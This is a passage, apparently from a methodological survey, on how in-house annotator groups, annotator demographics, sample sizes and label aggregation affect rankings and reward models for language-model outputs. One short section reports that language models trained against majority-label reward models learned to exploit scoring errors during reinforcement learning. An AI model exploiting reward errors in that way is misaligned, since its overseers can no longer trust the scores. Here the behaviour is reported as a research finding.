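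An in-house group could test at little expense whether its ranking depends on its guidelines, by asking a second team to rank outputs for a sample of prompts with those guidelines and a third team to rank the same outputs with only the general question. If the second team agrees with the original group and the third doesn't, the ranking depends on the guidelines, and any report of it should include them in full.

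### Measuring agreement between groups

Comparisons like these need a measure of cross-group reliability. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, extended Cohen's kappa for this purpose:

cross-group kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement between groups) / (disagreement expected by chance).

Every comparison uses one annotator from each group. If each group has only one annotator and the answers are categories, the result is ordinary kappa.

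Two groups can have a low cross-group kappa because they hold different views or because nobody agrees with anybody. To tell these apart, Wong and colleagues divide it by the agreement within the groups:

adjusted cross-group kappa = cross-group kappa / √(kappa within group 1 × kappa within group 2).

They tested this on four million judgements of facial expressions in short videos. Annotators in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur used the same form to say which emotions they saw in the same videos.

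| Emotion | Groups | Within each group | Between groups | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City and Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Contentment | Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Awe | Mexico City and Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |

For sadness, people agreed with people in the other city almost as often as with people in their own. For contentment, people within each city had a fairly consistent idea of what the emotion looked like, but the two cities' ideas had nothing in common. A researcher who had recruited only in Kuala Lumpur would have found a respectable agreement of 0.64 for contentment and had no reason to doubt the result. For awe, agreement was poor both within and between cities, and the adjusted figure suggests that the cities differed less than the 0.08 implies.

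The adjusted figure becomes unstable when agreement within the groups is close to zero. For information content under the guidelines of pairs 1 and 2, the crowdworkers' figures give 0.13 / √(0.09 × 0.20), or 0.97. This is close to 1, the value for a perfect match, only because the three very small numbers are similar in size. Readers therefore need all the figures, not just the adjusted one.

Wong and colleagues show that the adjusted kappa is close to the correlation that two groups' average judgements would have if both groups were very large. For small groups, the expected correlation is this figure multiplied by the square root of the product of their averages' reliabilities. If two groups of three annotators each have a within-group correlation of 0.5, the Spearman-Brown formula gives each average a reliability of 0.75. The two averages should then correlate at 0.75 if the groups come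 from the same pool, but at only 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 if they come from different pools with an adjusted figure of 0.6. Recruiting more people from those two pools can raise the correlation no higher than 0.6. Wong and colleagues give graduate students who share an office as an example of a group whose high agreement may not extend to people outside it.

### Repeating a round later, or elsewhere

Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023), in *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, argue that researchers should routinely collect the same judgements more than once, at different times and from different pools of annotators, and then compare agreement within each round, agreement between rounds, and the correlation between the averaged results. They applied these measures to nine datasets that they or other researchers had already collected three to five times.

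In one task, 15 crowdworkers per video picked the topics relevant to a short news broadcast. The researchers ran it three times, at least three months apart. Agreement between individual workers was low (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.42), but the averaged results of any two rounds had a rank correlation of 0.90. When the topics were all organisations, alpha was about 0.28 and the correlations were 0.85 to 0.87. Given these alphas, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts correlations of 0.92 and 0.86, so the later rounds behaved like new draws from the same pool (some workers may have taken part more than once). With three annotators instead of 15, it predicts only 0.69 and 0.54.

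Some judgements also change over time. About 20 years after the original WordSim-353 word-similarity task, researchers repeated it in two new rounds. The scores from these rounds correlated at 0.95 with each other, but at 0.84 and 0.87 with the original scores. The scores for "Maradona" and "football", and for "Arafat" and "peace", had fallen sharply. Rankings of chatbot responses may go out of date faster, because people compare a response with what they have come to expect from other models.

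The encouraging results came mostly from similar annotator pools. Only the facial-expression dataset compared clearly different populations, and its averaged results repeated poorly. None of the nine tasks involved ranking model responses, so they can't show how well such rankings would repeat.

### A psychologist, a postdoc and a doctoral student

Members of an in-house group can also have different training. *DepreSym* (Pérez, Parapar and colleagues, 2023) describes a project in which a psychologist, a postdoctoral computer scientist and a doctoral student in computer science each labelled 21,580 sentences. The sentences came from Reddit posts, and 37 search systems had picked them out as possible signs of depression. The annotators decided whether each sentence revealed something about its writer's own state in relation to one of 21 symptoms. The researchers used the labels to calculate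 how well each system had placed relevant sentences near the top of its results, so nobody ranked the systems directly.

On the first three symptoms, the median kappa between two annotators was 0.38. The annotators met to resolve ambiguities and labelled the same sentences again, this time without an "undecided" option, and the median kappa rose to 0.55. Over all 21 symptoms, the kappas were between 0.58 and 0.65.

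The three people's labels nevertheless put the systems in almost the same order as the official labels did. Kendall's tau with the official ranking was 0.98 for the psychologist, 0.95 for the postdoc and 0.94 for the doctoral student. A tau of 0.94 means that about 97% of the 666 pairs of systems were in the same order in both rankings.

These figures are too high, because the official labels counted a sentence as relevant only if all three annotators did, so each person was partly compared with themselves. Pérez and colleagues attribute the psychologist's lead to expertise, but strictness could also explain it, since someone who accepts few sentences will have a list close to the unanimous one. GPT-4's labels had no influence on the official ranking, so its results are a better guide to what an outsider with the same instructions would produce. It accepted almost three times as many sentences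 as the unanimous list contained, and its ranking still had a tau of 0.86.

These three annotators had different training but worked from one written definition, whereas Lee and colleagues' pairs did similar jobs but wrote different definitions. The ranking of the systems was consistent in the first case but not, for information content, in the second. The tasks were too different for a strict comparison, but a developer with a few hours to spare would probably gain more from defining the criteria more precisely than from replacing an annotator, unless the task needs knowledge that none of the annotators has.

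### Age, gender and ethnicity

Differences between demographic groups are harder to remove with a definition, especially in judgments of harm. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) looked for such differences in DICES-350, a set of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Each of the 104 annotators, all in the United States, judged every conversation on 16 kinds of safety problem. The researchers treated an annotator as having judged a conversation unsafe if they reported at least one of these problems.

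For each demographic group, the researchers divided its members' agreement with each other by their agreement with everyone else. A ratio above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders. To see which ratios could have arisen by chance, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the demographic profiles among the annotators and recalculated the ratios.

| Group | Members | Agreement within the group | Agreement with others | Ratio |
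|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Age and gender had no detectable effect by themselves, and Latine annotators were the only ethnic group whose ratio stood out (1.14). The differences were clearest when the researchers combined ethnicity and gender. White men chose "safe" almost three times as often as "unsafe", compared with about twice as often for all annotators. Because the researchers tested many groups, a few would have stood out by chance. Of the five ratios in the table, only the one for White men remained significant after a correction for this.

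Differences between individuals were much larger than any of these. If we treat these agreement figures as rough shares of the variation in verdicts, about 17% of the variation among White men reflected differences between conversations that other annotators also perceived. Another 4 or 5% reflected a view that White men shared only with each other. The remaining 78% came from individual differences and inconsistency. Knowing that an annotator was a White man would therefore have helped very little in predicting that person's verdict on a given conversation.

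The low ratios matter just as much to anyone putting together a panel. In this sample, Asian women agreed with people outside the group more than with each other, so the category didn't reflect a shared point of view, and one Asian woman among three colleagues could not have represented the views of the other eight.

The traits that matter also depend on the task. Prabhakaran and colleagues analysed a second dataset, in which about 4,300 people from 21 countries judged how offensive social media posts were. Age and region both had detectable effects. North Americans' agreement was 0.143 with each other and 0.110 with people elsewhere. Background is especially likely to matter in judgements of safety and offence, and neither dataset shows how much it affects rankings of, say, travel advice.

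### Values, and responses that leave no room for them

A more recent study, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), covers everyday requests such as travel recommendations and help with writing. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people through the polling company YouGov, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 prompts in a local language and picked the best of four responses. One was the standard answer from Meta's Llama 3.3. The researchers had prepared the other three to represent two opposite values and a balance between them.

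Most prompts concerned one of two contrasts from research on global values, either secular versus traditional values or personal autonomy versus economic or physical security. The researchers scored each person from 0 to 1 on both contrasts by averaging that person's choices. Most scores were near the middle, but every country had many people in all four combinations of values. An in-house group from one country can therefore miss much of the variation within that country, and adding a colleague from abroad wouldn't necessarily fix this.

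Part of the spread is probably noise. About 14 of each person's 20 prompts concerned these contrasts, or roughly seven per contrast if they were evenly divided. If people had picked at random among the three prepared responses, their average scores would center on 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.15, and some people would still fall into each of the four combinations. The survey shows that people choose differently when the responses express different values, but it is weaker evidence of how many people hold firm preferences at either end.

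The models varied much less than the people. Zhang and colleagues collected answers to the same prompts from 21 models and had GPT-4o classify the values in them. In English, all the models leaned towards secular values and personal autonomy, and their scores matched only 41% of the human ones. An ordinary set of four sampled responses included at least one that expressed traditional values 15% of the time, and at least one that emphasised security 30% of the time.

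No choice of annotators can make up for responses that are too alike. If all four responses to a question about grief are secular, a religious annotator and a secular one can only rank them by clarity or warmth. If they agree closely, the organisers may wrongly conclude that religion made no difference. Zhang and colleagues found the same limitation in PRISM, a dataset of scored chatbot responses with demographically balanced annotators and many conversations about values. They call it the most diverse open dataset of its kind before theirs, but its responses were so alike that standard training methods couldn't learn preferences along the two contrasts from them.

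Their remedy is to ask one model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values". This raised coverage of traditional values to 60% and of security to 53%. Meta used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of about 233,000 comparisons from the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of responses in the dataset. An in-house group can use the same prompt at almost no cost. But the wider range of responses makes sense only if the developer wants to know about differences in values. It would distract a team that is choosing between two versions of a model, because users will see only what those versions normally write.

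### When a narrow group is enough

Whether a narrow group of annotators is a problem depends on what the ranking is for. According to Coyne, concerns about diversity are misplaced when annotators are extending the designers' judgement. If a company decides that its assistant should sound formal, three employees who understand the house style can apply that decision better than a representative sample of the public. Coyne adds that companies have a legitimate interest in how their products sound.

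The opposing view is that developers' choices affect millions of people who had no say in them. Coyne accepts this for some questions, such as whether a model should take a side in a political controversy, and would have developers seek binding public input on them. Annotators who judge what a community finds offensive should reflect that community. For questions about harm, a wide range of people may be more useful than a proportional sample, because those at risk may notice dangers that others miss.

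Both views can be right because they apply to different questions, which one round of ranking often mixes together. "Which response is better?" could mean better by company policy, more accurate, or more pleasing to users. Colleagues can answer the first, and they can answer the second if they know the subject or look things up. They can only guess at the third, and their agreement mainly shows that they guess alike. The wording should make the annotators' role clear. Coyne contrasts "Which best fits company policy?" with a question about what most people would find offensive.

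A stated standard doesn't always justify a narrow group, however. If the standard refers to other people, as in "rank first the response that users would trust most", the annotators need to know what those users think. The developer can check whether they do by asking a sample of users to rank some of the same responses.

Coyne also warns against misrepresenting the role annotators play. A company that selects annotators who agree with its staff and then describes the results as the public's preferences avoids responsibility for its own choices. When the annotators are three colleagues, an honest description might be "the response our team preferred under the attached guidelines".

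### Describing a small group without identifying it

Readers can judge a narrow group only if they know in what ways it was narrow. Inel and colleagues recommend recording annotators' relevant characteristics along with the history of the data. In a small group, though, the usual table of ages, genders and nationalities can identify people. This is a problem even in much larger groups, since only two of the 104 DICES annotators were White millennials. *DepreSym* gives results separately for its psychologist, postdoc and doctoral student, so anyone who knows the laboratory could probably guess who assigned which labels.

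Most of what readers need isn't personal. A report on an in-house round should include:

- the number of annotators, and how many judged each item;
- how the organisers chose them, and whether they were authors, staff, students or contractors;
- whether any of them had worked on the models, and whether they knew which model wrote each response;
- the languages and subject knowledge that the task required, and whether everyone had them;
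- the full guidelines, including any rules that the group worked out in discussion;
- agreement on each criterion before discussion, and any agreement with a second group;
- whose preferences the ranking is supposed to represent.

Organisers should report any personal characteristics of the annotators that could plausibly affect the result. They can describe the group as a whole, for example "all three were native English speakers who worked in software", and should avoid combinations that single someone out. If one person's background matters, such as a lawyer's in a round about legal answers, organisers can state that the group included a lawyer without linking that person to a set of rankings. If they publish individual judgements under random codes instead of names, colleagues may still recognise someone from an unusual pattern of answers, so organisers may need to release only pairwise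 totals.

Annotators should also have a real choice about what the organisers disclose. In the datasets that Prabhakaran and colleagues used, annotators described themselves, could decline any demographic question and signed a consent form first. Letting people decline can leave gaps in the data. Similarly, the respondents to OpenAssistant's survey were mostly male and may not reflect all its volunteers. An employee may also find it hard to refuse a manager. Showing the group the exact description before publication lets each member object to any detail that would identify them.

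## Resampling studies of how many annotators and prompts are needed

Even readers who know who the annotators were can't tell how much the result depended on them or on the prompts they happened to see. Organisers face the same problem when they plan a round, because time and money limit the number of judgements. With 300 judgements, they could have one person judge each of 300 prompts, three people each of 100, or five people each of 60. N prompts with K annotators each take N × K judgements (K here counts annotators, not responses), so for a fixed total, adding annotators to each prompt means using fewer prompts.

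Few researchers can run a real round for every combination of annotator and prompt numbers. Instead, they take a dataset in which many people judged each item and draw smaller simulated rounds from it. If the better model usually wins these, it should usually win a real round of the same size too.

### Resampling prompts and resampling people

Suppose five colleagues have each compared a new model with an old one on the same 60 prompts. To see how much the result depends on the prompts, the organisers draw 60 at random from the set, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They recalculate the new model's win rate and repeat this thousands of times. The spread of the win rates shows how much a different set of similar prompts might change the result. To see how much the result depends on the people, they draw five colleagues in the same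 way and use all of each one's judgements.

A common shortcut is to resample the 300 judgements individually, as if 300 different people had made them. This can greatly understate the uncertainty. Suppose, as an extreme case, that three colleagues prefer the new model on every prompt and the other two always prefer the old one. The new model wins 180 of the 300 judgements, or 60%. The shortcut gives this figure a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 2.8 percentage points, so the lead looks secure. But the round contains only five opinions, and five coin tosses split three to two more often than not. Resampling the people instead gives a standard error of 22 points.

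Real annotators' preferences are less fixed than this, but someone who likes long answers will probably like them on most prompts. The shortcut treats that consistent preference as noise that averages out.

### When more annotators per item help

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, tested budgets from 100 to 50,000 judgements, with up to 500 annotators per item. They used five sets of human labels to estimate how people's answers to an item typically split, then simulated labels from people and from two models. Model A's labels came from the same distribution as the people's, while model B's had noise mixed in, so A was better by construction.

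For each budget and split, they calculated a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one in the simulation if the two models were equally good. The table gives the smallest budget at which the p-value was below 0.05, the usual threshold, and, in brackets, the number of annotators per item that worked best at that budget.

| Human labels | Matching the most common label | Matching the full split of answers |
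|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensive posts | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Tweets about work, first question | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Tweets about work, third question | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

The best balance between the number of items and the number of annotators per item depended mostly on what the researchers measured. If a model only had to match the most common label, one or two annotators per item were best in four of the five datasets. In one simulation with 2,500 judgements, the better model scored higher 86% of the time when one person labelled each of 2,500 items, but only 65% of the time when ten people labelled each of 250. Much larger groups worked better when a model had to match the full distribution of labels, so that a 60–40 split and a 90–10 split counted as different answers.

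Two of the researchers, Korn and Welty (2026), conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks* that three to five annotators per item are often too few, and that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten. This is reasonable advice for a developer who wants to know how opinion divides. The question of which model people prefer on average is closer to the case in the middle column of the table, where extra items usually helped more.

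With the largest groups in the table, a budget of 500 covers only six conversations at 80 annotators each, and a budget of 250 covers one tweet at 240. So few items can be enough only because the simulation adds noise to model B's answers on every item. Real models are better at some prompts and worse at others, so six prompts are too few to choose between them. The simulated models also gave as many answers per item as the people did, so part of the benefit of adding annotators came from running the models more often. The researchers could not afford to collect new judgements, so they have not checked their recommendations on any.

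Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, ran similar simulations for numerical scores on seven datasets, six about abusive or offensive language and one of product reviews. They compared each model's average score for an item with the annotators' average. With a medium difference between the models, 100 annotators per item worked best in six of the seven datasets, and the total number of judgements needed ranged from 2,000 to 100,000. Halving the difference between the models raised the lowest of these totals from 2,000 to 10,000.

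Homan and colleagues also counted the items on which each model came closer to the human annotators, which resembles a count of head-to-head wins. They conclude that this measure benefits more from extra items than from extra annotators. Their detailed results only partly support this. At the medium difference, 100 annotators per item was still best in six of the seven datasets, and groups of 1 to 50 did best only when the difference was larger.

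### Keeping track of who judged what

Both sets of simulations treat an annotator's judgements as independent from one item to the next, the same simplification as drawing the 300 judgements one by one. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by resampling real labels from datasets that identify each annotator.

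Every annotator in the DICES safety data had judged every conversation, so the researchers could compare two ways of sampling annotators. With tracking, they drew one set of annotators by computer and used it for all the conversations. Without tracking, they drew a new set for each conversation, so no one person's strictness could affect the whole round.

At 5,000 judgements, the p-value for accuracy (matching the most common label) was 0.045 when the computer tracked the annotators and 0.019 when it did not, both below the usual threshold of 0.05. For a smaller difference between the models, 25,000 judgements were enough to detect the difference in accuracy without tracking, but even 50,000, the largest budget the researchers tried, were not enough with it. Tracking also raised the best number of annotators per conversation on one measure from 40 to 100.

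They found a similar effect in the toxicity data, where the same few people had labelled each batch of 20 comments. When the resampling kept these batches together, accuracy and three other measures needed 2,500 judgements instead of 500. The true increase could be from about twofold to tenfold, because the researchers tried no budgets between 250 and 500 or between 1,000 and 2,500.

The annotators in these three studies labelled comments, conversations and reviews rather than ranking model responses, and the researchers scored models by how closely the models' labels matched the annotators'. Homan and colleagues suggest that the method could also work when people rate models' responses directly, but they didn't test this. The numbers of annotations in these studies are therefore a poor guide to how many rankings a developer needs. The problem with repeated annotators should also affect rankings,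 though, because someone who ranks 60 sets of responses brings the same tastes to all of them.

### The smallest difference a round can detect

Sometimes a round has too few judgements however the organisers divide them. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, applies a standard formula to pairwise choices. Write δ for the distance between a model's true win rate and 50%. To have a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 0.05 threshold, a developer needs about

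n = 2.63 / δ²

independent judgements, not counting ties.

| True win rate | Judgements needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 66 |
| 60% | 263 |
| 55% | 1,051 |
| 52% | About 6,600 |

Halving a model's lead quadruples the number of judgements needed to detect it. If annotators call a fifth of the pairs a tie, detecting a 55% win rate takes about 1,300 judgements instead of 1,051. Three hundred judgements without ties can reliably detect a win rate of about 59% or more, so a round of that size will often miss a real but modest improvement.

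Many comparisons are much easier than this. Lee examined 34 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors choose between two responses. Each pair had at least 200 judgements. About 26 judgements would have been enough for half the pairs. But in six of the 34 pairs, the leading model won no more than 60% of the time, and those pairs typically needed about 500 judgements each. Comparisons between two versions of one model are likely to fall in this harder group.

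Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements to estimate the size of the lead. In Lee's example, a model wins 56% of 50 judgements, which gives a required sample of about 730. But with only 50 judgements, the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 70%. At 70%, the developer would need only 66 judgements, and at 42%, the model that won the pilot would be the worse one. A pilot can therefore show that a difference is very large, but it can't determine how many judgements are needed when the models are close.

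Concentrating judgements on particular types of prompt rarely helps much. Lee proves that if the differences between the models are spread across many types of prompt, no allocation does substantially better than following the normal mix of prompts. Concentrating on the types that best distinguish the models helps only if a few types contain most of the difference and the developer can collect enough judgements to identify them.

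All the figures in the table assume independent judgements. Lee shows that even a tiny correlation can make a small difference undetectable. If every pair of judgements in a round has a correlation of 0.001, no number of them can provide as much information as 1,000 independent ones, and detecting a 55% win rate takes more than that. Lee found almost no correlation between judgements of the same prompt on Chatbot Arena, but people rarely submitted the same prompt twice. The check also grouped judgements by prompt, not by person, so it doesn't show whether judgements are independent when the same five people make all of them.

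### Which annotator should judge which responses

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, studied how to assign work to annotators so that repeating an evaluation gives the same ranking of systems. Professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese translation systems on 181 documents. Three translators judged every system's translation of each document, and the researchers resampled these judgements to simulate many smaller studies.

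They measured stability by comparing the simulated studies in pairs. Under their strict test, a pair counted as stable only if every statistically significant difference in one study went in the same direction in the other.

The clearest result was that the same person should judge all the systems' versions of a document. For English–German, this roughly doubled stability compared with assigning versions to translators without restriction. If a harsh translator happens to get most of one system's work, that system looks worse than it is. Giving each translator the same number of outputs from every system, but from different documents, helped less. When annotators rank responses, the same person automatically judges every system's response to a prompt.

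Riley and colleagues also found that judging a set of documents once gave more stable rankings than judging half as many documents twice. This seems to conflict with the advice to use more than ten annotators per item, but Riley and colleagues wanted to order systems by average quality, not to record the range of opinion. For an average, a short calculation explains their result. Suppose J annotators share the work equally. If P is the variance caused by differences between prompts, A the variance of the annotators' personal leanings towards one model, and E everything else, then the win rate has a variance of

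P/N + A/J + E/(N × K).

With a fixed budget, N × K doesn't change, so E/(N × K) stays the same however the organisers split the judgements. Using more prompts reduces P/N. A/J falls only when more people take part, whether they judge the same prompts or different ones.

The evidence on how evenly to divide the work was less consistent. Equal workloads gave more stable rankings for English–German, but very unequal workloads gave more stable rankings for English–Chinese. The English–Chinese translators agreed poorly on individual documents (an average Kendall's tau of 0.29) but closely on the overall order of the systems (0.85), so a study that relied on only a few of them tended to reach the same overall order. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal workloads, along with training to reduce differences between annotators. This is sensible for an in-house round because the organisers can't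 know in advance that any one colleague's overall order will match the others'.

All the simulated studies drew on the same seven English–German or six English–Chinese translators. Stability here therefore means that the ranking stays the same when the work is redistributed among those translators. It doesn't show what ranking a new group would produce.

### Five colleagues and 300 judgements

Suppose five colleagues can each make 60 judgements, choosing between a new model's response and an old one's. The two models are close, so each judgement has a variance of about 0.25 when a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. Pairs of colleagues agree on 70% of prompts, so P is (0.70 − 0.50)/2 = 0.10. The colleagues' personal win rates for the new model vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so A is 0.05² = 0.0025. E is the remaining 0.1475.

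The organisers could give all five annotators the same 60 prompts, give each of them different ones, or have them all judge a shared core of 20 and then 40 more each on their own. They could also rotate the annotators so that each works with several others, as Riley and colleagues did with their English–German translators. Five people form ten pairs, and each pair could judge 15 prompts, so every prompt would get two judgements.

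| Design | Prompts | Standard error for these five people | Standard error for any five from the same pool | Margin of error for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone judges the same prompts | 60 | 4.6 points | 5.2 points | ±6 points |
| Everyone judges different prompts | 300 | 2.9 points | 3.6 points | No estimate |
| 20 shared prompts, then 40 each | 220 | 3.3 points | 4.0 points | ±11 points |
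| Rotating pairs | 150 | 3.4 points | 4.1 points | ±7 points |

These figures give every prompt equal weight. Different assumptions would change them, but the pattern would stay much the same whenever prompts differ far more than annotators do.

Giving each annotator different prompts produces the most precise win rate but doesn't measure agreement. If one annotator favours the old model, the organisers can't tell whether that person has unusual taste or had unusual prompts. Giving everyone the same prompts produces the best estimate of agreement and is best for choosing the winning response to each prompt, since five opinions are more reliable than one. However, it makes the comparison between models less precise. The new model would need a true win rate of about 67% to have a 90% chance of a significant result, compared with 62% if everyone judged different prompts.

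For comparing two models, rotating pairs look like the best compromise. They give nearly the same precision as the shared core and a noticeably better estimate of agreement. The shared core does let all five colleagues discuss the same 20 prompts afterwards and see whose judgments differ from the others'. Neither design will reliably reveal a personal leaning of 5 points, because even when two colleagues judge the same 60 prompts, the difference between their win rates has a standard error of about 7 points.

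### What more prompts cannot fix

As the five colleagues judge more prompts, P/N and E/(N × K) shrink towards zero, but A/J stays at 0.0025/5 = 0.0005. The standard error for any five people from the same pool therefore cannot fall below 2.2 points, the precision of 500 independent judgements, even if each person judges 10,000 prompts.

At that limit, the new model would still need a true win rate of about 57% to have a 90% chance of a significant result. Detecting a true win rate of 55% that reliably would take at least 11 people, however many prompts they judged. Dividing the original 300 judgements among ten colleagues instead of five takes no more judging time. If everyone judges different prompts, it lowers the standard error from 3.6 to 3.3 points and the limit from 2.2 to 1.6.

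Five people are also too few to show how much people in the pool differ. Resampling five colleagues can't add opinions that none of them held, and it underestimates the variance between people in the pool by a fifth on average.

More prompts also cannot correct for a preference that the whole office shares. None of these standard errors includes that preference, because A measures only how colleagues differ from each other. Only judgements from outside the office could reveal it.

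## What disagreement does to trained reward models

Five colleagues who judge the same prompts will split 3–2 on some of them. Counting votes is enough to find which model wins, but a developer who also uses the judgements to train a reward model has to decide how to record the split in the training data. If three annotators prefer response A and two prefer response B, the developer can use a single label for A, five separate comparisons, or a "soft label" of 0.6, the share of annotators who preferred A.

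### Three ways to record a 3–2 vote

Write g for the score gap r(A) − r(B), and σ(g) = 1/(1 + e^−g) for the probability the reward model gives to A being preferred. The loss for this pair is then

- −log σ(g) with a majority label;
- −3 log σ(g) − 2 log(1 − σ(g)) with five separate comparisons;
- −0.6 log σ(g) − 0.4 log(1 − σ(g)) with a soft label.

The majority loss keeps falling as g grows, so training on this pair alone would widen the gap without limit. The soft-label loss is lowest when σ(g) = 0.6, which means a gap of log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. Five separate comparisons give five times the soft-label loss, so they lead to the same gap but give the pair five times the weight of a pair with one annotator.

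The majority label also makes the model learn faster from a pair that split the annotators 3–2. If the two responses start with equal scores, training on the majority label pushes the scores apart five times as hard as training on the soft label, and as hard as a 5–0 vote would.

In practice, no gap becomes infinite, because the model uses the same parameters for every pair and learns from many similar pairs. Suppose a fixed share of people prefer A-type responses across a large class of prompts, and five random people judge each pair.

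| People who prefer A | Gap from soft or separate labels | Majority labels that favour A | Gap from majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 68% | 0.77 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 84% | 1.64 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 94% | 2.79 |

Majority voting roughly doubles every gap here, so halving the scores afterwards would undo most of the exaggeration. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) found something similar for comments that five people had rated for severity of cyberbullying. A model trained on majority labels predicted the split of votes with an error (Brier score) of 0.294. Adjusting its probabilities afterwards, still using only majority labels, cut the error to 0.164. Also training on the full votes cut it to 0.137.

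A soft label from five people is a rough estimate of the share of the whole pool that prefers each output. If the pool were evenly divided, five people would vote 4–1 or 5–0 on 37.5% of pairs. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that when the true share is between 30% and 70%, estimating it to within 10 percentage points takes 28 to 97 labels per pair, depending on the confidence required. A small in-house group can't supply that many, so the reward model has to combine labels from similar pairs to learn how people divide.

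Separate labels may work better when there are few annotators. In *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026), an image-classification study, the two approaches gave indistinguishable results when the model was trained on everyone's labels, and both were much better calibrated than majority voting. With fewer annotators per image, training on one label at a time predicted the split better in all 12 combinations tested. Both losses have the same minimum, so the difference presumably comes from the path training takes to reach it.

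### Majority and soft labels compared

The most direct comparison for language models comes from Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. They trained the same small Llama models with majority labels and with soft labels on each of four datasets that have several votes per pair: MultiPref (about 8,000 pairs after processing), HelpSteer2 (9,000), HelpSteer3 (20,000) and PersonalLLM (40,000).

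They also trained a Gaussian reward model, which gives each response a mean score r and a spread s that represents how much people differ over it. The probability that someone prefers A to B is

Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a 3–2 vote, the fraction inside Φ should be about 0.25. But a mean gap of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1 fits the vote exactly as well as a gap of 2.5 with a spread of 10. Comparisons alone therefore can't fix the scale of either quantity.

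Fang and colleagues solved this with two "anchor" labels per response, which record whether it passes a low and a high quality threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of people would pass a response at the low threshold and 50% at the high one, its mean and spread are both 1. If those figures are instead 69% and 50%, the mean is still 1 but the spread is 2, so people disagree more about that response.

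The table shows accuracy on two benchmarks, RewardBench and PPE-P, for reward models built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Reward model | MultiPref: RewardBench | MultiPref: PPE-P | HelpSteer3: RewardBench | HelpSteer3: PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, soft labels | 71.7% | 59.3% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Single score, majority labels | 75.9% | 57.1% | 77.7% | 60.3% |
| Gaussian | 73.2% | 57.7% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
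| Gaussian with anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.4% | 58.2% | 83.8% | 61.4% |

Neither soft nor majority labels consistently produce more accurate reward models. Soft labels have a clearer advantage in calibration on PPE-P. After training on MultiPref, the Brier score was 0.236 with soft labels and 0.295 with majority labels. A model that answered "50%" to every question would score 0.25, which is better than the majority-trained model's score. On RewardBench, however, the majority-trained MultiPref model was more accurate and slightly better calibrated.

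The anchors brought the largest gains, but those gains are poor evidence for the value of modelling disagreement. Fang and colleagues obtained the anchors from a strong existing reward model or from AI judges, so the anchored models had information about quality that the other three lacked. Some of the gain could come from that information alone.

Accuracy also only partly predicts how a reward model will perform in training. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, built ten reward models by flipping different shares of their training labels, and treated each in turn as true human preference. The accuracy of the other nine had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the quality of the language model's output when the reward model picked the best of several responses, and 0.61 when it guided reinforcement learning. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced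 quite different results.

In Fang and colleagues' study, soft-label, majority-label and plain Gaussian reward models did about equally well at picking the best of several responses. But during reinforcement learning, the language models guided by the majority-label and Gaussian versions soon got worse, because they learned to exploit errors in the scores. This is the study's best evidence for soft labels, though a larger reward model, not people, graded the output.

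### Scores on contested pairs

Ideally, a reward model would score the two responses in a pair closer together when people disagree about which is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang and colleagues) tested this on 500 held-out pairs each from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. One of its reward models was trained to predict HelpSteer2's averaged 1-to-5 scores. The average gap between the scores it gave was 1.57 on pairs where nobody opposed the majority and 1.22 on contested pairs. On pairs where annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions, the gap was 1.34, almost as large as when nobody opposed the majority.

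Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority label made the models less confident overall. In MultiPref, the average probability given to the winner fell from 0.79 to 0.67 for agreed pairs and from 0.66 to 0.58 for agreed ties. The models became no better at telling contested pairs from agreed ones. Zhang and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random contested pair as more doubtful than a random agreed one, which would be 0.5 if the model were guessing.

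| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
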